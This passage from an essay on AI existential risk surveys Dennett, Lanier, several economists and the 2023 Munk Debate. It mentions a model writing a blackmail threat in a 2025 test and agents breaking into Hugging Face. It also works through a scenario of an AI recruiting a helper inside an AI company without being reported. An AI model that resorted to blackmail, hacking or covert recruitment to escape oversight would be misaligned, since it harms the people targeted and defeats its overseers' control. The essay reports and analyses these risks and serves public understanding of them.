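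By 2023 Dennett took loss of control more seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction published that May, lists him as a signatory, with his Tufts title. The center verified signatures by email or personal contact, so his is probably genuine.

Dennett's signature fits his essay, which had already described systems that reproduce and escape control, better than it fits his 2015 article. But signing committed a person to very little. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, then explained that he did not believe AI could cause human extinction. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had read the statement as putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Dennett may have read it similarly. When Tufts Now interviewed him that autumn for *Daniel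 Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), his central concern was still the destruction of trust.

### Lanier and the people inside the machine

Lanier objects to the term "artificial intelligence". In "There Is No A.I.", published in The New Yorker in April 2023, he wrote that computer scientists had grown up on *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*, and that such stories had become "an almost religious mythology". In *Hidden*, Grunberg quotes him describing GPT-4 as something like a version of Wikipedia with much more data, "mashed together using statistics". Lanier thinks of AI as a form of collaboration among people, because people wrote the text that language models learn from, just as they wrote Wikipedia.

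When UnHerd asked Jaron Lanier whether his title meant there was nothing to fear, he replied that he had publicly said people could destroy themselves with the new technologies. His website lists a Guardian interview from November 2022 under the headline "Extinction is on the table", and another from March 2023 under a headline about the danger of AI that "drives us insane". Lanier thinks such insanity could lead to extinction. He told The Guardian in 2023 that people might become unintelligible to one another and no longer act sensibly enough to survive. He had long made a similar complaint about social media, that its algorithms bring out people's crudest tendencies.

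Lanier calls his remedy data dignity. *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI* quotes his proposal to connect digital work with "the humans who want to be known for having made it". In some versions, people would be paid whenever a model used their work, and technology companies would collect fees for arranging this. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a recording of his talk at Berkeley, adds that calculating "provenance" would explain a model's answer by showing which pieces of human work influenced it most.

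That calculation is difficult. Removing one person's work, retraining the model and comparing the results can miss her influence if someone else contributed the same information. If two gardeners posted the same cure for tomato blight, a chatbot could still give the cure if either post were removed, so each gardener would appear to have had no influence, although together they supplied the whole answer. A fairer method averages each person's influence over every possible group of contributors, which would credit each gardener with half. But 30 contributors can form more than a billion groups, and language models are trained on the writing of millions of people. Companies would have to use rough estimates, and most payments would probably be small. If a company divided $1 billion a year equally among a billion contributors, each would get a dollar a year.

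Better tracing could also help with safety. If developers could trace a blackmail threat, such as the one in Anthropic's 2025 test, to a handful of thrillers, they would know more about why the model wrote it. But developers also train models by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and a habit learned this way may not come from anything a person wrote. To counter premise 3, Lanier would also need to show that AI will have no aims of its own, which doesn't follow from its human origins. A company, for example, consists entirely of people but can still do things that none of them wants.

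### Could manipulation lead to an existential catastrophe?

Dennett's and Lanier's fears compete with the fear of extinction for public attention, but all of them could be justified at once. Manipulation could also contribute to an existential catastrophe. Premise 1 lists persuasion among the tasks that confer power, and a system could get money or access to computers by talking people into helping. A government might use persuasive AI to make its rule permanent, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe. Dennett feared something close to this when he wrote of people "acquiescing to our own subjugation". Loss of trust would make premise 5 more likely to be true, because people who can't tell real evidence from fake will struggle to agree that a system has become dangerous.

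A machine might not need to persuade many people. Suppose it needs help from one employee of an AI company, and each employee it approaches has a 2% chance of agreeing. If it could approach 100 of them without being reported, it would have about an 87% chance of finding a helper. But if each one also has a 10% chance of reporting the attempt, and a single report ends the plan, that chance falls to about 17%. So people's willingness to report such an attempt matters as much as their resistance to it.

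### How persuasive is AI?

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford that first appeared in June 2026. The researchers ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human, so the AI systems were close to what Dennett meant by counterfeit people.

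The human persuaders included debaters who had competed at world championships. They chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems in the first two experiments moved people an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Nobody in any group of human persuaders matched this average. A coaching tool that let the debaters practice against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

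| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The third row suggests that AI won by making more claims. It made about 37 factual claims in a normal conversation and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. They were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of that partner's claims were wrong.

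In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked with either an AI system or a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised 21.3 pence more per person than the control group, and the fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported that the strongest persuaders in the study were two Claude models from Anthropic, a company Clark co-founded.

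These results support the claim that AI can already beat people at one of the tasks in premise 1, but the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies and a £1 bonus. Persuading an engineer to disable a safety system would be a different task, and a friend might have more influence than any stranger.

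The study also complicates Dennett's diagnosis, because people found the AI more human but less persuasive when the researchers slowed it down. This suggests that a machine could manipulate people without disguising itself as human. It doesn't prove that seeming human is useless, since the restriction changed several things at once.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

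### What the law requires

By late 2026, several governments had adopted parts of Dennett's proposal. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-made content. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher. These penalties may be milder than Dennett wanted, but they are large enough to matter to a big company.

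China has required both visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since September 2025. It then added rules on AI services that behave like humans. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom human-like agents before those rules took effect in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported.

Congress did not pass either of the two 2023 labeling bills that Stanford HAI mentions, so Americans depend largely on state laws. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide what they are to sell something or influence a vote. New York requires AI companions to remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. Dennett sent his manuscript to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus the night before Marcus testified to the Senate in May 2023. Marcus still wants a national ban, and in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding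 AI from impersonating humans* he argued in 2026 that anyone's appearance can now be faked for almost nothing.

Labeling AI output is most useful when the lie is about identity. If a caller sounds like your daughter and asks for money, you know the call is a fraud once you learn that the voice is artificial. A label helps much less with a political argument, which may be just as convincing no matter who wrote it. Disclosure laws can therefore protect some of the trust Dennett cared about, but they are a weak defense against the manipulation he thought would follow.

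### Would watermarks and penalties work?

Dennett compared watermarks for AI to those on money, but a central bank puts security features on genuine notes, so a note without them is suspect. Dennett wanted the mark on the fakes, and a criminal has good reason to leave it off. If most AI systems marked their output, people might trust an unmarked fake even more than they do now.

Text is especially hard to watermark. One common method uses each word to divide the possible next words into two equal lists, and nudges the model toward the first list. A human writer will pick from that list about half the time. Suppose a watermarked model does so 70% of the time. In a 200-word message we would expect about 140 such words instead of 100, which is far too large a difference to be chance. In a 20-word message we would expect 14 instead of 10, and about one human message in 17 would score that high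 by chance.

Rewriting also weakens the watermark. If another program paraphrases the 200-word message and keeps only a quarter of the original word pairs, the expected count drops from 140 to 110, which is too close to the human average to prove much. Watermarks in pictures and sound can be harder to remove, but a determined forger can attack those too.

Open models create a bigger problem because anyone who downloads one can switch off the watermarking software or train the model to stop leaving marks. Dennett's liability rule would address this by making developers pay for what others do with their models. It would probably also stop many companies and universities from releasing open models, while doing little about copies already circulating or developers in countries that ignored the rule.

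Governments could instead give people a way to prove online that they are human, much as central banks mark genuine banknotes. This would fit the comparison with money better and would still work if forgers removed every watermark. But it could make anonymous speech much harder, and a person with valid proof could still paste in AI-written text.

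## Why have prominent economists doubted that AI will end humanity?

Economists who doubt that AI will end humanity ask how far ahead anyone can forecast, whether one system could outgrow all its competitors, and whether investors behave as if the end were near. They seldom argue about what minds or machines are like. A few other economists have instead modeled the danger mathematically to estimate how much risk is worth taking and how much people should spend to reduce it.

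### Can anyone see that far ahead?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and co-founder of the blog Marginal Revolution, has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, according to Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. In a talk partly reproduced in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), he wondered how the worry had become intertwined with charity work against malaria.

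But Cowen expects AI to change a great deal. In his March 2023 essay, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he wrote that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", safe from foreign attack and radical technological change. He thought that period was ending. He argued that the first people to use the printing press or fossil fuels had no real idea what would follow, and that we can't foresee the effects of AI any better. He recommended agnosticism, which meant treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

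Cowen is right about the history, but his conclusion follows only for detailed scenarios. An engineer can warn that a reactor design may melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change the world economy. If AI could cause a catastrophe in 20 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Someone who is agnostic can't be confident of either doom or safety.

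Cowen also complained that nobody had modeled the danger. In May 2023 he told the podcaster Russ Roberts that climate scientists have many models, which people can inspect and test against data, while two decades of discussion about AI had not produced one. According to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also found people worried about AI too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to prevent something "far from certain".

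The first complaint was a little too strong, because Alexander Turner and his colleagues had published their power-seeking theorems, a mathematical model of premise 3, in 2019. But nobody had a model that estimated the chance of extinction from data, and nobody does now. If someone published one, critics could at least see which assumptions to attack.

Cowen was still largely optimistic in 2025. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) predicted an age of unprecedented flourishing, along with a crisis over what it means to be a person. So Cowen largely accepts premise 1, that AI may exceed us at important tasks, but doubts that anyone can reason from there to extinction.

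### Could one system outgrow the rest of the world?

Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, has argued since a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that a single AI system is very unlikely to improve itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. He points out that economic growth usually comes from many small innovations that spread between firms. In 2023 he listed what a sudden takeover would require: one system finds a vastly better way of improving itself, the method works on nearly every kind of task, competitors don't copy it, the owners don't notice, and the system acquires radically different goals as it improves.

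A simple calculation shows why he finds this hard to believe. Suppose one system starts with a thousandth of the world's AI capability. To match all the others combined, it must grow about a thousandfold relative to them, which is ten doublings. If its rivals double their capability every year and it doubles every six months, catching up takes ten years. To catch up within a month, it would have to double every three days.

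This makes an overnight takeover look much less likely, which weakens premise 5. But the five premises don't require one system to defeat all the others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked in a group of about 700, and rival AI systems could together push people aside even as they compete with each other.

In 2018, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who later wrote *I think we will be ok*, gave another reason not to worry. An AI that wanted more power might have to create a new system that was better at getting it. But the new system might not share the AI's goals, which is the same problem we face, so the AI might decide not to create it. This is a clever argument against premise 3, but it works only if the AI can't solve the alignment problem either.

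Hanson also questions whether we should mind being replaced. He regards AI systems as our descendants, and points out that human descendants also end up with values their ancestors would dislike. A villager from 1700 might be appalled by modern views on religion and marriage. Hanson asks why such change is so much worse in machines if we accept it in our great-grandchildren.

He questions whether the outcome would be a catastrophe, not any of the five premises. On Bostrom's definition, a future full of flourishing machine minds might not be one. But the comparison with children works best for a slow and peaceful succession, since parents who may accept their children's strange opinions don't accept being killed by them. And if Searle was right about consciousness, the machine descendants might feel nothing.

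### Small gains and nearer harms

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, doubts that AI will transform the economy soon. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work it would affect by the average savings on that work. He estimated that about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, were exposed to AI, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. With average cost savings of about 14%, productivity would rise by only about 0.66% over the decade.

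He worries more about job losses, manipulation and what companies and governments will do with AI than about machines turning on us. Those are real dangers, but his calculation is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. It uses savings from early tools on tasks that AI could already help with, so it leaves out what later systems might learn to do. A system can also be dangerous without making anyone more productive. The attack on Hugging Face took considerable hacking skill and presumably added nothing useful to economic output.

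Acemoglu has also given a reason for caution. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) summarizes his work with Todd Lensman as showing that society may do best to delay adopting a transformative technology if some of the harm is irreversible. Waiting gives people time to learn how dangerous the technology is. Extinction is irreversible, so anyone who thinks AI could cause it has a strong reason to apply this result.

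Kaushik Basu, a Cornell economist who used to advise the Indian government, is sometimes close to the skeptics but doesn't reject the risk. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, published in September 2026, he writes that AI agents "could run amok", form swarms and turn against their creators. He considers it "more realistic" that a handful of super-wealthy people will use powerful AI to set up an Orwellian global state and end democracy. He wants a special wealth tax on the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income.

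He also calls proposals to pause or ban the most advanced AI sensible, but fears they will fail because each company and country gains by continuing while the others stop. That supports premise 5. If the global state he describes lasted forever, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Basu has since kept both possibilities open. He wrote in *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, in November 2026, that nobody can rule out AI giving rise to a vastly superior species, and that people may have to learn to live alongside it as apes have had to live alongside us. But most of the article is about inequality, and he proposed giving ordinary people a share of the world economy's profits.

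### Why don't worriers bet against the stock market?

Cowen returned to the subject in 2026, asking why people who really expect AI to end the world don't act on that belief in the markets. Shapira summarizes Cowen's post *Mistakes in financial economics* as saying that doomers should be buying puts. A put is the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable when the market falls.

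A bet on extinction can't be collected, because the bettor and the person who owes the money would both be dead. A put option would pay only if share prices fell first, while exchanges still worked and there was time to spend the winnings. Someone who expects AI to make companies richer until a sudden catastrophe would expect the puts they bought each year to expire worthless.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, gave Cowen a different answer. People worried about AI safety had mostly advised him to buy, and following their tip about the chipmaker Nvidia had paid off well. They believe that AI will be enormously powerful and might kill everyone, but only the first belief affects share prices much. For an investor, he wrote, the opposite of their view is "it's all a bubble". He admitted that it was a little embarrassing for worriers to look so much like optimists.

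Shapira replied that someone who fears extinction can still accept current share prices. His own valuation came to about 20 times next year's expected earnings, roughly what investors were paying. In a simplified example, the shares of a company that pays out all its earnings are worth next year's earnings ÷ (*required return* + *yearly chance of extinction* − *growth*). An investor who wants 8% a year, sees no danger and expects 3% growth would value the shares at 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, times earnings. Another investor wants the same 8% but sees a 5% chance of extinction each year, or about 40% over ten years, and expects AI to raise growth to 8%. She would also value the shares at 20 times earnings.

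Evidence from option prices has also been disputed. Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, discussed his claim that speculators saw only a 1.6-in-100,000 chance, over two centuries, of a shock that would destroy more than half of all capital. One reader looked up put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that their prices did not match this figure at all.

A successful bet against the market wouldn't prove much either. The economist Kotlikoff (2026) reported on November 1, in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen 8% since October 6. Someone who had bet against it at the peak would have made money, but Kotlikoff was worried about a financial crash and wasn't predicting the end of humanity.

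### What interest rates can tell us

Interest rates are a better test because faster growth and extinction both push them up. If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save now. If they may not be alive later, they also have less reason to save. Either way, borrowers must offer more to persuade anyone to lend. In a standard model, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

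*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is time preference, or how much people prefer having something now to next year. The hazard *δ* is the chance of extinction each year, and *g* is the growth of consumption. *γ* is risk aversion, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

| What people expect | *ρ* | *δ* | *γ* × *g* | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no danger | 1% | 0% | 1 × 2% | 3% |
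| A 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1% | About 1% | 1 × 2% | About 4% |
| A 3% chance of extinction every year | 1% | 3% | 1 × 2% | 6% |
| AI raises growth to 10%, no danger | 1% | 0% | 1 × 10% | 11% |
| AI raises growth to 10%, with a 3% yearly hazard | 1% | 3% | 1 × 10% | 14% |

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that investors expected neither a wonderful transformation from AI nor a deadly one, because inflation-adjusted interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than a few decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. Interest rates are useful evidence here because lenders who expected extinction would want more interest now, rather than a payout they could never collect.

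The argument from low interest rates is much better at ruling out extreme beliefs than moderate ones. A 3% annual risk of extinction, which amounts to about a 60% chance within 30 years, would add about three percentage points to long-term interest rates, and that would be hard to miss. But a 10% chance within ten years, roughly the figure Evan Hubinger gave, would add only about one point. A 5% chance over 20 years would add about a quarter of a point, which the effects of government borrowing and central bank policy could easily hide. Low rates are therefore evidence against imminent doom, but not against a risk of a few percent, which would still make AI a serious danger.

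The theory also assumes that people respond to growth in a simple way. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar matters less to them later. If it gives them something new, such as a treatment that adds decades to their lives, they might save more to afford it, which would push interest rates down.

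Competition for wealth could raise interest rates instead. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more of the work it does. This gives people another reason to hold on to their wealth, so lenders want extra interest. In the paper's main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%.

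Investors' reactions to new AI models give a more direct test. As *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains, beliefs about AI should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to it. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, so the new models don't seem to have frightened them. However, the study covered a limited number of releases, all before the incidents of 2026.

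Yields have since risen in several countries, but this doesn't show that investors fear extinction. Mansabdar, in *Making AI Equitable Requires Markets and Governments to Share the Gains*, attributed part of the rise in November 2026 to the enormous sums AI companies were raising. Borrowing to build data centers pushes up interest rates even if no lender expects AI to end humanity.

### Betting on the end of the world

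Another way around the problem of collecting is to pay the pessimist first. *Betting on bad futures* credits the idea to Garett Jones, another George Mason economist. The pessimist can spend the money immediately, but must pay back more if the world still exists on an agreed date.

Bryan Caplan, also at George Mason, made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to destroy the world.

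Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year. Suppose Yudkowsky would normally pay 3% a year after inflation to borrow money, so that he would repay $147 in 2030 for $100 received in 2017. For the bet to be a good deal for him, his expected repayment must be lower than $147. Because he pays $200 only if the world survives, he has to think there is at least a 27% chance that it won't.

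But a bank loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% after inflation should prefer the loan to the bet, however certain he is of doom. Caplan wrote that he saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky also had a playful motive. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to save the world.

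In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan says he paid a second opponent, Greg Colbourn, $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date in 2030. Doubling his money in less than four years is a return of at least 19% a year. With the same 3% comparison, the bet is worthwhile for Colbourn only if he thinks the chance of doom is at least 44%. Caplan "scoffs" at the idea of extinction but acknowledges that AI has advanced much faster than most people expected in 2017.

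He adds that he has never met a doomer who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is awkward for anyone nearly certain of an early end, but much less so for someone who puts the risk at 10% and so will probably have to repay the debt. Many people who worry about AI also want to prevent the catastrophe, and bankrupting themselves wouldn't help.

Caplan's confidence rests partly on his comparison of AI, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. If he is right, premise 1 will take a long time to come true. His two bets on extinction can't settle much beyond 2030, and the stakes are too small to show how strongly anyone holds their beliefs.

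### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist known for his work on economic growth, asks what people should do if the risk is real. In his 2023 paper, he takes the chance of extinction as given and compares it with the benefits of AI.

In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a chance of killing everyone. People should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Americans' choices about safety suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is initially worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

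With a 1% yearly risk, people should stop running AI when the value of a year of life reaches 10 ÷ 1, or 10. How long that takes depends on *γ*, the measure of risk aversion in the interest-rate equation. If *γ* is 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, so they should run AI for 40 years, which would increase their consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to 5, below the starting value of 6, so they should never start.

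Jones then considers a single gamble in which society either adopts AI and immediately faces a chance of extinction, or carries on with 2% growth. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
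|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, money can make people only so much better off, so even infinite riches are worth only a small risk. Longer life is different because it lowers the chance of dying, which extinction risk raises. Jones also finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble than richer people, including those making the decision in Silicon Valley, because extra consumption does more for the poor.

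The figures in the last column, including the one-in-four chance that everyone dies, assume that people must accept the gamble now or never. Jones notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better. Without the medical benefits, about 0.5% of the population would die each year who would otherwise have lived, or about 5% over ten years. On this rough accounting, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many readers will think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover.

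### How much should we spend on safety?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is more than gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000.

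His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. It also assumes that enough money could eliminate half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He puts no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In January 2026 he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

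The headline figure of 15.8% is hard to reconcile with his starting point. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person and eliminate a third of the 1% risk, but by his own reckoning, eliminating all of it would be worth only $100,000. The model appears to include ten years of safety work but only one year of the consumption people give up to pay for it.

Spending one year's GDP on reducing AI risk would cost $85,000 per person. If the risk of extinction is 1%, that spending lowers it by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person, less than it costs. If the risk is 5%, the spending lowers it by 1.25 points, which is worth $125,000. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If they are right, spending on that scale could be justified even for people who care only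 about themselves. At lower risks, the case for spending depends on whether the first few billion dollars of safety research do much more good than the average dollar. That is plausible for a small field, but nobody has measured it.

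## What did the 2023 Munk Debate show?

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, asked an audience to vote on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". *Munk Dialogue on AI* (Munk Debates, 2023) describes a sold-out evening at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Most of the audience backed the resolution both before and after the debate, but the side arguing against it won because the series gives victory to the side that gains votes.

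None of the famous outside critics took part. Yoshua Bengio spoke for the resolution with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had circulated the 2015 open letter. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) describes a format of six-minute opening statements, brief rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion, and closing statements.

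### What each speaker argued

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published the transcripts.

Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system could pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible could order an obedient superintelligence to do it. Or people could gradually hand over control because companies, armies and governments run by AI would outcompete those run by humans. This last scenario resembles Daniel Dennett's fear of ceding authority to machines, except that competition could cause it even if nobody overrated the machines.

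Bengio said he had changed his mind because of GPT-4, whose abilities came from more computing power and data rather than new science. He also relied on instrumental convergence, arguing that a system may try to control its surroundings, including people, if it has to survive to reach its goal. He did not think GPT-4 itself was dangerous. It lacked deliberate reasoning, but many researchers were trying to add it, which he thought might take decades or only a few years. About 18 months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers.

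LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He expected people to start with machines much less intelligent than themselves, run them in isolation and improve them gradually. He also expected them to build machines with no wish to dominate, and illustrated this point with orangutans, as he had with elephants in 2019. If criminals got hold of powerful AI, he expected the good people, who are more numerous and better funded, to have even more powerful AI.

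Mitchell said that present systems have no desires and that people are too ready to see minds in them. Her example was a newspaper report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to him to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. She looked into it and found that a person had suggested using such a worker and had typed everything in for the model, which couldn't access the web. She also thought society's many layers of institutions and technology would protect it from any sudden shock.

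| Speaker | Superhuman AI in the foreseeable future? | Central claim | Premises at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | The power of AI is growing faster than people's wisdom in managing it | 1 and 5 |
| Bengio | Yes, perhaps in 5–20 years | Most goals give a system reasons to survive and seek control | 3 and 4 |
| LeCun | Yes, but important parts are missing | Engineers will make AI docile, or they won't build it | 3, 4 and 5 |
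| Mitchell | No | AI is a tool with no will of its own | 1 and 3 |

LeCun and Mitchell therefore disagreed with each other about premise 1, that AI may come to exceed humans at the tasks that confer power. Steven Pinker complains that staged debates reduce a complicated subject to two sides, and the participants in this one held at least three positions.

### Would people refuse to build a dangerous machine?

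The debaters clashed most directly over premise 5, whether people will correct a system in time. LeCun told Griffiths that if AI could not be made safe, "we're just not going to build it". He pointed out that people in the 1950s had seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then abandoned them because of radiation and the spread of nuclear material.

Tegmark thought commercial pressure had already "thrown all our wisdom out the window". Companies had connected powerful systems to the internet, taught them to write code and taught them to manipulate people, all of which researchers had warned against for years. Drug companies had once asked the public to trust them too, he said, until their medicines killed people and governments made them prove safety before selling anything.

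LeCun's nuclear car is a good example of restraint, but its danger was well understood and a country lost little by giving up the idea. A company that stops building a more capable AI may lose its whole business to a rival that continues. Tegmark's example is also inconclusive, because governments did eventually control drug companies, though only after disasters that humanity survived.

By von Wendt's account, Tegmark put the existential risk from AI above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark gave as one in 100 million. These figures differ by a factor of at least ten million. Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio put existential risk at 10–50%, but Bengio corrected him, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI, not extinction, and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

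### How the two sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, listed several ways the speakers were answering different questions. He sided with Bengio and Tegmark but also criticized them.

One misunderstanding was about whether an estimate of the risk should include the efforts people will make to prevent a disaster. Byrnes compared AI to fire. A fire chief thinks about fires constantly, and her work is the reason they rarely spread through a modern city. An outside observer might notice that they rarely spread and conclude that they are no great problem. LeCun spoke like the outside observer when he said there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would work on it.

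The speakers also kept moving between present systems and future ones. The resolution mentioned neither language models nor a date, yet all four argued about how soon AI would reach human level and whether language models would get it there. Byrnes remarked that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would deny that it was an existential threat. LeCun told Griffiths that language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe at human level, but he was confident they would never reach it. Much of his reassurance about language models was therefore a prediction about their technical limits.

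Mitchell argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied, much as Freitas-Groff had to Pinker, that Mitchell was assuming the risk is small. Byrnes also complained that all four speakers and the moderator slipped from asking whether there was a risk to asking what governments should do about it.

The resolution could also be read as claiming either that a risk exists or that doom is likely. Suppose two audience members both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. One votes for the resolution because a 5% chance of extinction is plainly a threat, and the other votes against it because humanity will almost certainly be fine. Their votes cancel out even though they agree about the odds. The organizers had used different wording for an earlier podcast, *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, in which Mitchell argued against Stuart Russell. That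 resolution called the quest for true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time", so someone who thought the risk was small but larger than other existential risks could have agreed with it.

### What the skeptics' defenders said

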